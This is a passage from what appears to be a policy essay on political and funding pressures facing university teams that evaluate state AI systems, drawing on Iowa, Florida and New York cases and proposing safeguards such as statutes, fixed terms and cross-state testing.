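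In spring 2023 the legislature moved $500,000 from the research center that helped pay for the sensors to the state's agriculture department. Zumbach said that cleaner water comes from better practices on the land. Another Republican, Norlin Mommsen, said the state already had "a ton of monitors" (Iowa Public Radio, *Iowa water quality sensors could lose funding under bill on governor's desk*, 2023). They had a point, since new wetlands remove nitrate and sensors only measure it, but without measurements the state can't tell whether its wetlands are working. An agency with a faulty benefits tool could similarly argue for spending money on fixing the tool rather than testing it.

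The sensor network survived with less money. *Iowa State University will continue to help fund water sensors* (Jordan, 2023) reports that the research center, at Iowa State University, absorbed part of the cut and planned to reduce its support from $375,000 to $250,000 over two years. A foundation also helped. *Support Iowa Water Quality Monitoring* (2026), a fact sheet from the Iowa Environmental Council, which is campaigning for the network, says that sensors have gone without repairs and that the university has had to remove some.

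In 2026 lawmakers approved $300,000 for the network, then changed the bill to give the money to the state's environmental regulator. Mommsen said the university could still apply to the regulator for it. Little Village (2026) reported that counties, a city and a conservation group had by then promised about $530,000, enough to run the network until June 2027. Some of that money comes with limits on where the university can spend it, so places that don't pay could lose their monitoring. An AI laboratory that relied on voluntary payments from agencies would have a similar problem, since the agencies with the worst systems would have the least reason to pay.

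These three cases made the news because something went wrong, so they don't show how often states retaliate. Universities sometimes contradict their states safely. The University of California team that refuted the savings claims for a medicine dispenser helped get a law repealed, though a state agency supported the team. Nobody can count the evaluators who softened a finding or chose a safer subject.

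### Pressure from Washington

Federal research money could make a university less dependent on its state, but since 2025 it has brought its own political risks. That February, the NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead payments for the research it funds. When a University of Iowa microbiologist asked how he could help, the head of research told him to call legislators as a private citizen. She wrote that the university had "limited ability to publicly fight this", according to emails obtained by The Gazette. Administrators were also worried about the state legislature, which controls a large part of the university's budget. Federal courts blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026.

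Cuts aimed at particular subjects matter more to evaluators. News From The States reported that the NIH ended a grant of nearly $520,000 for research at Iowa on how to persuade unvaccinated older adults to get their shots. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it was ending awards that didn't fit its priorities, including some on misinformation and diversity. A test of whether chatbots repeat vaccine myths, or whether a fraud tool makes more errors with Spanish speakers, is close to those subjects. A laboratory that depends on federal grants might avoid such tests.

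New York's center relies mainly on a private gift and state money, but many of its researchers work at universities that need federal grants. Its two interim directors work for Columbia and Cornell. In 2025 both universities settled with the federal government to recover research funding, Columbia for more than $200 million and Cornell for $60 million.

### How far tenure protects an evaluator

Supporters of university testing reply that professors are still freer than agency staff or contractors. An agency can withhold its own staff's report, and a contractor who embarrasses an agency may lose the next contract. A tenured professor can publish a finding the governor hates and keep her job. The Florida case supports this reply, because three tenured professors sued their own university, stayed in their posts and got the policy changed. Open publication helps too, since officials can't easily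 suppress a report that co-authors at other universities already have.

But engineers and research staff without tenure do much of the work in an AI test. Jones was a research engineer, and Alonzo didn't have tenure either. Three cases are too few to show that tenure made the difference, and the Florida professors also had lawyers and national press coverage. Still, a university may be a less secure employer than a state agency for these staff, because it can usually let a research engineer's one-year contract expire without giving a reason, while an agency usually needs a reason to dismiss a permanent civil servant.

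The Florida ruling may also protect evaluators less than it protects expert witnesses. Walker was considering testimony that professors gave for outside groups, whereas a test the state commissions is part of the evaluator's job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The Court left open whether this applies to scholarship, and several appeals courts have since made an exception for academic work. That exception would probably cover a professor's article but might not cover an engineer's report on the labor department's software.

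Tenure protects a job but not a program's budget, and legislators can weaken tenure itself. Patrick tried to end it at Texas's public universities but failed. An essay by Jones led one Iowa lawmaker to say he might stop supporting tenure.

### Safeguards

A founding statute can require a center to test certain systems and publish the results, so that a governor can't quietly redirect it. But the legislature can still change the statute. Iowa lawmakers amended the research center's provisions in state law in the same budget bill, though they had to vote on the change in public. The new text in the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 558* diverts at least a third of the money appropriated to the center's fund, or $500,000 if that is more. New York's governor launched that state's center, which is not known to have a statute of its own.

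Multi-year funding works best if the money arrives in advance or comes from a dedicated fee, because a later legislature can usually cancel a promise of future money. Having several funders also helps. In 2017 Iowa lawmakers proposed cutting the university's flood center, then restored most of the money after the university pointed out that the cut would endanger a large federal grant. New York's center has some of this protection because the $30 million gift can pay staff for several years whatever the legislature does, though the state's operating support is less secure.

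A fixed term protects a director if nobody can remove her early without good cause. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, but five or six would probably be enough for a state center. New York's center has not announced terms for its permanent leaders. Its engineers would also need multi-year contracts. Someone outside the university's administration should handle complaints from officials, since Alonzo's troubles began with a phone call to her chancellor.

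The contract should give the university the right to publish without prior approval. The agency could have the same 30 days as a developer to ask for corrections, but no veto. The deadline matters because the Florida pediatrician got his permission too late to use it. The contract could also copy Florida's rule against considering viewpoint or content. New York's center is not known to have such a guarantee.

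None of this helps if an agency never orders a test of its own system. A legislature or state auditor could order the test instead, so the agency would not be the client. California's reviews of insurance bills are already done for the legislature rather than the governor.

The state could also hire another state's university, whose budget and trustees it doesn't control. Teams from other states already review the work of state audit offices. Two universities that test each other's governments might both be lenient, so a pool of several states would be better than a pair. Privacy laws may make it hard to send claimants' records across state lines, but visiting testers could work on the agency's own computers.

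New York's center has some of this protection because its researchers at private universities don't work for the state. But they use Empire AI's computers, and the governor's office helped bring the researchers together. If the center tests one of New York's own systems, the state could ask a university in Connecticut or Pennsylvania to repeat the test.
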